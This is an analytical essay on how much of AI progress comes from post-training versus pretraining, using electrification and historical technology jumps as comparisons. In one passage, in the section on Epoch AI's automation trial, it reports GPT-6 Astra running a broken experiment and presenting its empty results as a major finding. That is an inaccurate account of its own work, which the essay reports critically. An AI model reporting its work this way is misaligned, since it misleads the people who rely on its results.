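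Aschenbrenner's essay reports tests by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, comparing versions of GPT-4 on the same agent tasks. These tasks require a model to carry out many steps by itself. The base model succeeded at 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI first released, after post-training, succeeded at 20%, and better post-training, tools and scaffolding later raised this to nearly 40%.

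This is closer to the evidence we want, because the gain didn't come from a new generation of base model. However, OpenAI has published little about how it made later versions of GPT-4, so some extra pretraining may have contributed. The rise from 5% to 20% also comes partly from getting the model to respond to the task at all, since a base model may fail just by writing the wrong kind of text. The later doubling is more impressive in that respect, but the figures don't separate the effect of further training from that of tools and scaffolding.

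### What reasoning models added

OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated how much more pretraining GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. The group fitted an S-shaped curve to the test scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their estimated training compute, then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. On a test of PhD-level science questions, this was about 9 times GPT-4o's training compute.

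Epoch AI repeated the exercise for two mathematics tests and several other models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from about 1, which means no gain, to about 100, which is larger than most of the gains in the 2023 survey. The central value was around 10.

Epoch AI could divide up the gain because users could switch Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking on or off. It attributed the model's improvement over its predecessor with extended thinking off to training, and the additional gain from switching extended thinking on to longer thinking. The two contributions were roughly equal. Because compute-equivalent gains multiply, an equal split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3 from each, not 5. However, even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, so some of the gain attributed to training may come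 from longer answers.

The improvement was broad but uneven. On about 10% of the benchmarks where Epoch AI could compare suitable pairs of models, scores showed essentially no improvement, and on most of the rest they rose by more than 5 percentage points. The models hardly improved at working out where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. They improved much more at mathematics, perhaps because a program can check the answers and because companies have worked hard on it. This explanation doesn't fit every case, since several reasoning models also beat GPT-4.5, a larger model known for its writing, on a test of creative, open-ended answers.

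The 10% figure probably makes reasoning look more widely useful than it is. Benchmark designers like questions with definite answers because these are easy to mark, and reinforcement learning also works best on those questions. A similar count of the tasks in an ordinary office would very likely include more that had not improved.

The tenfold estimate is a rough guess for several other reasons. Epoch AI had only a few models with usable compute estimates, and some may have seen the test questions during training. It also had to guess which base model was behind each reasoning model. The newer GPT models on its curve benefited from better pretraining methods as well as more compute, which makes compute look more effective than it was and could make the estimated gain too low. Very large gains refer to a purely hypothetical model, because there isn't enough text to train one many orders of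 magnitude bigger in the ordinary way.

### Longer thinking costs money every time

Pretraining is a one-time expense, but the philosopher Toby Ord points out that a developer or user must pay for longer thinking at every use. In Epoch AI's data, extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as much.

Suppose a company can reach the same ability either by training a bigger model with ten times the compute or by having its current model think for longer. All the numbers here are invented. The current model cost $100 million to train, and the bigger one would cost $1 billion. An answer from the current model costs 1 cent normally and 15 cents with longer thinking. The bigger model does more calculation for each word, so its answers cost 3 cents. It requires an extra $900 million at the start but saves 12 cents an answer compared with longer thinking, so it becomes the cheaper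 choice after 7.5 billion answers.

Someone with one hard research problem should clearly pay the 15 cents. A company with hundreds of millions of regular users could pass 7.5 billion answers within weeks, and might decide to offer most users the weaker model. How much usable ability longer thinking adds therefore depends on who uses it and what an answer is worth to them. Davidson and colleagues point out that the running cost is little reassurance for safety testing, because using even an expensive method once is cheap compared with training a model.

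### Comparing models with equally good pretraining

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on pretraining loss that help separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining. This loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. So if two models have the same loss but very different abilities, better pretraining probably isn't the reason.

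There are several such pairs. The table combines scores from Kaplan's data, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). The scores are on Anthropic's own index, which combines many tests of ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
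| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About the same as o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Better than o3 | 137 |
| o3, a reasoning model | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with about the same loss. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than o3 but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. For these models, at least, reasoning training and longer thinking seem to have added more than a substantial improvement in pretraining did.

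Kaplan's data also strengthen Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was its predecessor with added reasoning training, and the nearly identical losses at least suggest that the base models were about equally good. The data don't help with the other uncertain part of Epoch AI's method, its compute estimates. Kaplan writes that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high. If the errors are larger for newer models, a curve fitted to such estimates will be too flat and the estimated gain too large.

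According to Radar Digital, Anthropic did not test every model under the same settings. An index built from standard tests will also favour the abilities that reinforcement learning improves most. Still, it is hard to attribute a 22-point gap entirely to test settings.

OpenAI's figures cover a longer period. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of 13 models the company had trained since GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was only slightly better on this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

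Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a different view and describes the various later methods as mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. This is compatible with Mowshowitz's account of what changed during those years, because Pachocki is describing what those changes depended on. If an ability requires both a good base model and the right post-training, it can't be credited entirely to either, just as nobody can neatly divide a factory's gains between its motors and its layout.

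Post-training probably accounts for less of the progress in 2026 than before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The difference between a 2025 model and a 2026 model will therefore usually include a large improvement in the core technology, so crediting all of it to post-training would be wrong.

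Even this break is uncertain. OpenAI measured the loss on a small dataset drawn from its own code, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not be adjusted for a change in how newer models divide text into tokens. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. If the early figures understate improvements in pretraining, Mowshowitz's conclusion about 2023 to 2025 overstates the contribution of post-training.

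### How fast does AI software improve each year?

Researchers estimate software progress to measure how quickly gains from different methods accumulate, which estimates of a single method's gain can't show. Software progress is the yearly factor by which better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) collects four studies, mostly of pretraining, whose main estimates range from 3 to 16 times a year. The range is far wider when it includes the margins of error for these estimates and for those from the studies' alternative methods.

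The article gives a guess that software progress, including post-training, runs at a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The gain from early reasoning models would equal about one year of software progress at that rate, or about two years at a factor of 3 a year.

There is hardly any evidence on post-training's share of this progress. Estimating it requires knowing how much compute each company uses for post-training, which companies rarely publish. The only yearly figure the article found for post-training alone is 3 times, from an Anthropic safety policy that called it an informal estimate and gave no reasoning.

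Even a well-measured yearly rate could mislead. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10 times a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The article's author doubts that algorithms alone improved that much, and thinks better data explains a large part of the change. Some improvements also become more valuable as training runs grow. In one set of small experiments, replacing an older design with the transformer, which most language models now use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at one scale and 26 at a scale thirty times larger. If post-training methods behave similarly, part of their growing value comes from bigger base models.

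### Does post-training still need almost no new compute?

"No new compute" was a fair description of training for the methods of 2022 and 2023, but never of use. InstructGPT's extra training took about a third of a percent of the original training compute, and prompting took none. Picking the best of 100 answers, however, multiplied the compute needed for each final answer by about 200.

Early reasoning models still needed fairly little extra training. Epoch AI thought that the models in its study most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. But 20% is much more than 1%, and for a very large run it is a lot of compute. If pretraining takes 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, 20% of that is 10<sup>25</sup>, or about thirty times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

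By late 2026 post-training had clearly become a big expense, although the leading companies don't publish its share of their compute. Lambert, who works on open models, says complete post-training at the level of the best systems is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it requires, and compares the situation to pretraining at the start of 2023. He also shows OpenAI's results for o1 on a mathematics competition, where accuracy rose with the compute used for both training and answering, so a company that wants more from this method has to keep spending money on it.

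Kaplan's article does set a rough limit on post-training compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable at the time, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification on social media that this total includes post-training. Post-training can't have used more than that for any of those models, but it could have been anything from a small part of the total to most of it.

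These totals also leave out some of the work. When developers train a small model on a larger one's answers, they normally count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's abilities for about 3% of the training compute, but only because somebody had already trained BERT. Companies also spend heavily on data, including the practice tasks on which models do reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's article reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's data costs run into billions of dollars.

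The claim that post-training needs "no new compute" is therefore out of date, but post-training could still take far less compute than pretraining for the same gain. On some tests, early reasoning models improved roughly as much as they would have with ten times the pretraining compute, while using less than 20% more compute, plus the extra needed to generate longer answers. That advantage will shrink if each further gain requires many times more post-training compute, and companies disclose too little of their spending to tell how far this has already happened.

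## Where does the comparison with post-training hold, and where does it fail?

Post-training and factory redesign both got far more out of an existing invention. They differ most in how long they took and who had to do the work. AI developers found the main post-training methods within about two years of having good enough base models, and their customers didn't have to rebuild anything to get the improved models. The comparison works better for the firms that use AI, which still have to fit it into their work. Forecasters disagree about whether more capable models will spare these firms most of that effort.

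### How long developers took

| Starting point | End point | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Paper on chain-of-thought prompting, January 2022 | 20 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | InstructGPT, January 2022 | 20 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 30 months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | o1 preview, September 2024 | 4 months |
| First factory motor, 1883 | Engineers understand the gains from unit drive, about 1901 | 18 years |
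| Good motors and cheap power, about 1917 | Rebuilt factories are common, late 1920s | 10–15 years |

The AI dates are those of public releases, so thirty months is too long an estimate of the technical lag behind ChatGPT. InstructGPT had demonstrated the method ten months earlier, and ChatGPT's base model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI finished training in early 2022. Much of the remaining wait was a product lag, which ended when OpenAI put the model in a free chat window.

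Four months is probably too short an estimate of the wait for o1. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and most of its models over the next three years were only slightly better at predicting text, according to its own loss figures. If GPT-4 was already good enough to learn long reasoning, the wait was about two years. OpenAI may also have had the method working privately well before it released a product.

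Chain-of-thought prompting is an odd case because it required no investment to try. Some GPT-3 users noticed in 2020 that the model did arithmetic better when they got it to show its working, but the paper that made the technique famous didn't come out until 2022. OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021, so few outsiders could experiment with it.

Developers seem to have needed about one and a half to two years from the first good enough base model. Engineers took 18 years to get from the first factory motor to a proper understanding of unit drive, which puts a motor on each machine. AI developers were therefore roughly ten times as fast. They could test an idea in days and didn't have to wait for anyone to build power stations.

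Copying was faster still. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its base model V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, less than a month later. R1 came four months after OpenAI's o1 preview, although OpenAI had not published its method. Knowing that something works seems to remove much of the delay.

The ten to fifteen years that factories spent rebuilding ended with higher output, whereas the AI lags end with a better model, so comparing their lengths is not fair. Nobody can yet say when the equivalent surge in output from AI will come.

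### Who had to change what

| | Factory electrification | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the complement | Factory owners, machine-tool makers and utilities | Mostly the company that trained the base model |
| What it replaces | Engines, shafts and often the building | The previous version of the model |
| What it costs | Often a new plant | Under 1% of training compute for most 2023 methods, much more by 2026 |
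| How it reaches users | One factory at a time | A software update for all customers |
| How long it lasts | Decades | Until the developer replaces the base model |

Past spending discouraged factory redesign but encourages post-training. A mill owner who had paid for a steam-driven building had a reason to keep using it, and a new layout usually meant abandoning it. An AI company has also spent heavily on its base model, but post-training makes that model more valuable, so the company has good reason to start at once.

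One company usually does both the initial training and the post-training, which also helps. Motor makers and factory owners each had some reason to wait for the other to invest, but OpenAI doesn't have to persuade another firm to post-train GPT-4. The advantage is smaller for scaffolding, which outsiders often build. *From GPT-4 to AGI* gives the example of Devin, a programming agent from a start-up. On a test of real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% by itself and 14 to 23% inside Devin.

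How an improvement reaches users greatly affects how abrupt it looks. Suppose there are 100 equal factories, and each one's output rises by 25% in the year it rebuilds. If five rebuild each year, total output rises by 1.25% of its original level a year for twenty years, so the national figures are smooth even though every factory's output jumped. If all 100 could rebuild in the same year, total output would rise by 25% at once. A model update is close to the second case, because every customer gets the new ability on the same day.

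Customers don't always use a new ability once they have access to it, though. When ChatGPT users had to pick reasoning models from a menu, fewer than 1% did so on a given day, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Customers' habits can spread a gain over time, much as factories' rebuilding schedules did. Unlike a factory, a slow customer can catch up in an afternoon, at least where the work around the tool doesn't have to change.

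### Is post-training more like a better motor?

One could argue that post-training improves the core technology rather than complementing it. If it teaches a model new abilities, it is like a more powerful motor. This argument has some merit, because reinforcement learning changes the model itself, whereas a new factory floor plan did not change the motor.

Researchers test whether reinforcement learning has added new abilities by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. In a hypothetical set of 100 problems, the base model has a 10% chance of solving each one on any attempt, and after reinforcement learning it always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 10 on average and the trained model solves 60. With fifty attempts, the base model solves more than 99 on average at least once, while the trained model still solves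 60. By this measure, training has made the model more reliable but reduced the number of problems it can solve.

Empirical results are mixed on whether reinforcement learning adds much to the base model. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites several studies in which it mostly sharpened the base model's existing tendencies, and one in which a cleverer way of sampling from the base model matched or beat it. The paper also cites work that found genuine improvement. The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes what reinforcement learning adds as "a few decisions the base model would not make". Those decisions would change little of the text a model writes but could greatly change what it achieves, because one mistake early in a proof can ruin everything after it.

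*Primitives and Paths* sorts cases by two properties of the base model. One is whether it ever produces a complete solution in an affordable number of attempts. The other is whether it can do each step separately. This gives three situations:

- **Amplification.** The model sometimes solves the whole problem, and training makes that happen more often.
- **Composition-limited.** It can do every step but almost never puts them together. Training may teach it to combine them.
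- **Acquisition-limited.** It can't do some of the steps, so it needs to learn them before rewards for right answers can help.

The first two situations fit the idea of a complement well. A model that learns to combine steps has a new ability, but all the parts came from pretraining. In the third situation, the developer has to improve the core, perhaps with more training on carefully chosen data. The evidence for this scheme comes from artificial tasks and three small models, so the scheme may not fully apply to the largest models.

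The objection is right about the game of Go. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on human games and then had it play against itself, and in 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol, playing at least one move that hardly any human would have considered. A year later AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone and beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to none. Learning from wins and losses was clearly the core technology there, since it worked without the human games. Language models are different because one that started with random settings would produce gibberish, never reach a right answer, and so never receive a reward to learn from.

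Post-training of language models still looks mostly like a complement to the base model, though less clearly than it did in 2022. A prompt is as separate from the model as a floor plan is from a motor. But reinforcement learning is closer to a second stage of building the motor when it uses a large share of a company's compute and teaches the model long chains of new combinations. One way to test this would be to apply the same post-training to a worse base model and measure how much of the gain disappears.

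### Would competitors have found it already?

Paul Christiano's case for smooth progress starts from the observation that things are easier to improve when people have spent little on them. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and expected this to reach something more like trillions. With that much money involved, companies should find the easy improvements early. He therefore expected coding assistants to start out poor and get better in small steps, without a sudden jump from useless to wonderful.

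He also argued that if a very powerful system is worth building for some sum, half that sum would probably have bought a weaker but still very profitable system six months earlier, and somebody would have built it. The weaker system would already have produced part of the gain.

Yudkowsky replied that a small improvement can carry a technology across a threshold. His best example is a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 more, the reaction dies away, but if they lead to 1,001, it grows until something stops it. An hour before the first working pile, there was certainly one that was almost good enough, but it produced no useful power. Likewise, the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not just slower versions of their first working aeroplane.

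Reinforcement learning has something like this threshold, because a model can learn only from attempts that succeed. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a problem right, and gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It will succeed once in every 1/*p*<sup>20</sup> attempts on average. The table also shows a five-step problem.

| Chance of getting each step right | Attempts per success, 5 steps | Attempts per success, 20 steps |
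|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | About 1 million |
| 70% | 6 | About 1,250 |
| 80% | 3 | 87 |
| 90% | 2 | 8 |

Training on the longer problem is hopeless at 50% and easy at 90%. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* proves a similar result, that when the only reward is for the final answer, any post-training method may, in the worst case, need exponentially many attempts to improve much on the base model. Competition would not help a company whose base model was too far below the threshold.

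But Christiano has a good answer, which the same table supports. A model that gets each step right half the time can already learn from the five-step problem. Practice on short problems should make it better at individual steps, so it can then learn from longer problems. A company could also spend ten times as much on attempts and start when the model's accuracy per step is nearer to 80% than 90%, or pay for a way to check each step. All of this would spread the gain over time. The gain would come as a real jump only if long problems were worth a great deal and short ones very little.

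The history of post-training partly fits each pattern. The Google researchers who introduced chain-of-thought prompting found that it helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, and often made smaller models do worse. GPT-3, with 175 billion, was one of the first models large enough. Instruction-following had no such threshold. People preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the full GPT-3. GPT-2 was already slightly larger than that in 2019, so a crude version of the method could probably have come earlier. GPT-2 would have followed instructions better, but it would not have been capable enough to do much that people wanted.

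Christiano's argument is therefore weaker for 2020 to 2022 than for later years. Few people had access to a model like GPT-3, and hardly anyone was paid to look for better ways to use it. By 2026 several rich companies were searching for the same improvements, so they should soon find any that are cheap and already possible. Competition does less to prevent a jump when a method doesn't work at all until the base model improves. It would even make the change faster, because everyone would be ready to use the method as soon as it worked.

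Christiano allowed for another exception, in which people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and then one day changed their minds. He thought a sudden takeoff very likely in that case. He had AI developers in mind, but the same reasoning applies to any firm that leaves a capable tool unused.

### Can a better model save firms from reorganising?

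In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks AI itself will eventually do most of the adapting, and he expects it to resemble a remote employee. He wrote that the models of 2024 knew nothing about the company they were working for, couldn't work on a problem for long without going off track, and couldn't operate a computer as a person does. He regarded these as fixable faults in models that were already fairly intelligent. He equated a model that could use only hundreds of tokens coherently to a person with a few minutes to think, and one that could use millions to a person with several months.

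A firm already knows how to use a remote employee. It has managers who assign work, colleagues who answer questions, and a way to give newcomers access to files. Earlier models, which can't yet work like a remote employee, need special software and changes to the way people work. Aschenbrenner expects that effort to take longer than the remaining improvements to the models, so he thinks the rise in economic value could be "somewhat discontinuous".

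It might even be sensible for firms to wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm can spend $300,000 to fit today's model into its work and save $200,000 a year. Normally it would go ahead, because the project would pay for itself in eighteen months. But if the firm expects a model next year that needs hardly any fitting, the project will have saved only $200,000 before it is obsolete, so the firm does better to wait. If thousands of firms reason this way, official statistics will show almost no benefit from the earlier model and a large one from its successor. The argument is weaker if some of the $300,000 is spent on things the next model will also need, such as tidying up the firm's records.

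Factory owners also had a drop-in replacement, electric line shaft drive, which swapped the steam engine for a motor and left the rest of the factory alone. It achieved little. A drop-in replacement for labour could still be worthwhile, although this precedent seems to count against Aschenbrenner, because fuel was at most about 3% of a factory's production costs, while wages are the largest cost in many office businesses. If tasks that AI could take over make up a quarter of a firm's costs, and AI does them for a tenth of the price, total costs fall by 22.5% with no reorganisation.

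Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt it will be so easy. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity in its second sentence, and Narayanan's later talk uses factory electrification as the model for how organisations will have to change. In their guide, they argue that the effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep improving quickly, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the AI system.

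Some of those obstacles are bottlenecks in other parts of the work. Earlier technology has already sped up many of the tasks that AI does well, so the remaining delays often come from slow approvals or rules that nobody has changed. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious. In law, Narayanan and Kapoor expect competition to absorb some of the gains. If both sides in a dispute can produce twice as many documents, neither gains an advantage and there is twice as much to read.

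Radiology is their most striking case. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan notes that the profession is on course to grow for decades, and that no particular skill at which radiologists beat AI seems to explain this. The job apparently involves more than the tasks one would list for it. An AI system doing a remote worker's job could run into the same problem in many offices.

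However, electrification is weaker evidence than it first appears that AI will take decades to pay off. Factories spent well over half of the forty years waiting for better motors, machine tools and power supply, and much of the rest replacing buildings, which an insurance office would not need to do. New firms can also avoid the problem, as North Carolina's new cotton mills did. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest in hospitals, courts and other places where a new firm has to follow the same rules as the old ones.

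Christiano took a position between the two. He expected weak AI to be deployed slowly, powerful AI quickly, and systems in between at intermediate speeds. On this view, the adoption lag would shorten steadily rather than in Aschenbrenner's single jump.

### How close AI was to a remote worker in 2026

By late 2026, AI companies had made a lot of progress on Aschenbrenner's list, most clearly in operating a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary desktop software, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes.

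Whole projects were harder. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out and 16% eight months later, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The later tests combined newer models with stronger scaffolding, according to the index's announcement in Human Progress, *A significant increase in digital labor automation*. Each agent got over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours of computing time per project, and a second agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. Some of the sixfold improvement is probably a delayed payoff from that scaffolding, but the figures don't separate its effect from that of the better models.

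Models seem to have been weakest at learning how a company works. The AA-Briefcase test gives them projects that would take weeks, with the relevant facts scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. In mid-2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met all the requirements on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Meeting every requirement is a strict standard, but on about a third of the tasks no model met even half of the requirements.

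In October 2026, Epoch AI tried to replace some of its staff's work by giving six models 11 tasks from that work and marking the results as it would an employee's (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It did this because it didn't trust the usual tests. Its earlier essay *How close is AI to taking my job* explains why. OpenAI had spent heavily on one such test, GDPval, for which hundreds of experts wrote realistic tasks from many occupations. Models did very well on it soon after its release but couldn't take over the jobs.

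The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is a failure, because they would have rejected or revised every piece if a colleague had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented this as a major finding about the models. A reader who didn't check the set-up could easily have believed it.

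In the November round, which included newer models, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of standard tests. In the October round, Hong and colleagues had found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks that call for judgment. A second agent that criticises the work, like the one in the freelance test, might correct some of the mistakes, so part of the shortfall could reflect ability that the models already have and that better scaffolding would bring out.

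These results give some support to the idea that value arrives in steps. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours. An AI draft with serious faults cuts this only to five, because the person still has to find and fix the faults, so output per hour doubles. Once the draft is nearly always acceptable and needs only a fifteen-minute check, output per hour is forty times the original rate. In one such case, Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work.

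Christiano disagreed that removing the last human would make that much difference. He expected that by then people would be adding only modest improvements, which a firm could skip if they took too long. Whether he is right depends on the work. A slightly cluttered chart is still usable, but a research result from a broken experiment is worse than no result. Even if each task stops needing people suddenly, an economy's many tasks will reach that point at different times, just as the hundred factories were rebuilt in different years. Aschenbrenner's jump requires many tasks to reach it together, which would be more likely if they all depended on the same missing ability, such as learning how a company works.

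The wider evidence on adoption is mixed. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of performance has been falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology. Factories had to wait for cheap power, among other things, so the falling price of AI should shorten the delay. But people can use AI every day without their firm changing how it works.

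Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the years up to 2026 better, since widely available models changed most firms only slowly. That doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, whose prediction was about a kind of AI that did not yet exist. The jump he predicted would probably now be smaller in programming, where firms already get some value from imperfect agents and have less left to gain at once. The jump would also be limited outside office work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the newest Claude model "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer, but points out that in most jobs using a computer is only one task among many. A sudden rise is most plausible in work done entirely on computers, in firms that have so far barely used AI and could hand over whole projects without a regulator's approval.

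## What do collections of historical jumps count, and what do they miss?

People who expect AI to progress smoothly often point out that sudden leaps are rare in the history of technology. Much of the evidence comes from AI Impacts, which looked for jumps in 38 historical trends. Most of these trends track a single feature, such as the size of the largest ship or the highest temperature at which a material superconducts, and very few track how much value people got from the technology. The collection could therefore miss a delayed payoff as large as that of factory electrification. But AI Impacts also chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this gap doesn't mean that jumps are more common than the collection suggests.

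### How AI Impacts measures a jump

The method compares each new data point with the one before it:

size of jump in years = (new value − previous value) / past progress per year − years since the previous value

AI Impacts gives the example of a technology that was at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has gained 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years of progress. If past progress was exponential, the same calculation works with the logarithms of the values.

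AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that before researchers can use the formula, they have to decide by eye whether a trend is linear or exponential and when it began. They also judge whether each jump is "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend. In sparse or noisy data, a new point can easily fall far from any plausible trend line, so a large jump there may mean little.

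The formula subtracts the years that have passed since the previous data point, so it doesn't count catching up. Suppose a record rises by 2 units a year, then nobody beats it for 30 years, and then someone beats it by 60 units. That is 30 years of progress in 30 years, so the jump is zero. The formula would therefore show no jump for a technology that stalled for lack of a complement and then returned to its earlier trend. If someone had taken a measurement every year during the stall, the previous data point would be only a year old, and the jump would be 29 years at the same past rate.

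AI Impacts also adjusts for lasting speed-ups. After two consecutive unusually fast data points, it generally treats them as the start of a new trend and compares the third point with that trend. This sensibly keeps a permanent change of pace from counting as a new jump every year, but it also means that a payoff spread over many years will produce one or two small jumps at most.

### Ten clear jumps of more than a century

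Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists the ten events that caused a robust jump of over a century:

| Event | What it improved | Jump (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
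| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of the longest bridge span | Over 100 |
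| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

On average, robust jumps of this size made up 14% of the progress in a trend. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

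Neither of the AI trends had a jump of ten years. AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend. But that trend was only two years old, and ten years was a very high threshold for such a fast-moving field. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. A ten-year jump the next year would have required eleven years of progress, which on a straight line would put the error rate below zero. AI Impacts also tried the logarithm of the error rate, which made a ten-year jump possible, and still didn't find one. AlexNet's greatest effect was probably to persuade researchers to use deep neural networks for many other problems, which one contest's error rate doesn't measure.

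The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that Grace calls a point only four years ahead of the trend "eye-catching". Hippke first estimated that a home computer from 1994 running a modern program could have matched Garry Kasparov, and later revised the date to 1997. Home computers did not reach that level until around 2006. Software therefore brought a substantial delayed payoff, but the ratings never jumped because programmers found the improvements gradually.

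### Jumps that were worth little

A big jump can also be a commercial or military disappointment. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners apparently never filled its cargo holds. Its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, where there was never enough demand for so large a ship. It lost money for years before its owners sold it in 1864, and it then laid telegraph cables. If AI Impacts had measured profit per ton, the *Great Eastern* would have looked worse than earlier ships.

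The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump depends on the past trend used for comparison. The 400-year figure assumes linear or exponential growth, but the British warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing along an even steeper curve. On that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* uses length instead of weight and finds a jump of about 40 years, since nobody built a longer ship until 1899.

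The Paris Gun shot shells 25 miles into the air, while the previous record that Grace could find was about a mile. Germany used it in the First World War to bombard Paris from 75 miles away, mainly to frighten Parisians. The shells carried little explosive, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun was accurate enough only to hit a city. Engineers could perhaps have built something similar earlier, but they had no good reason to trade so much accuracy for range.

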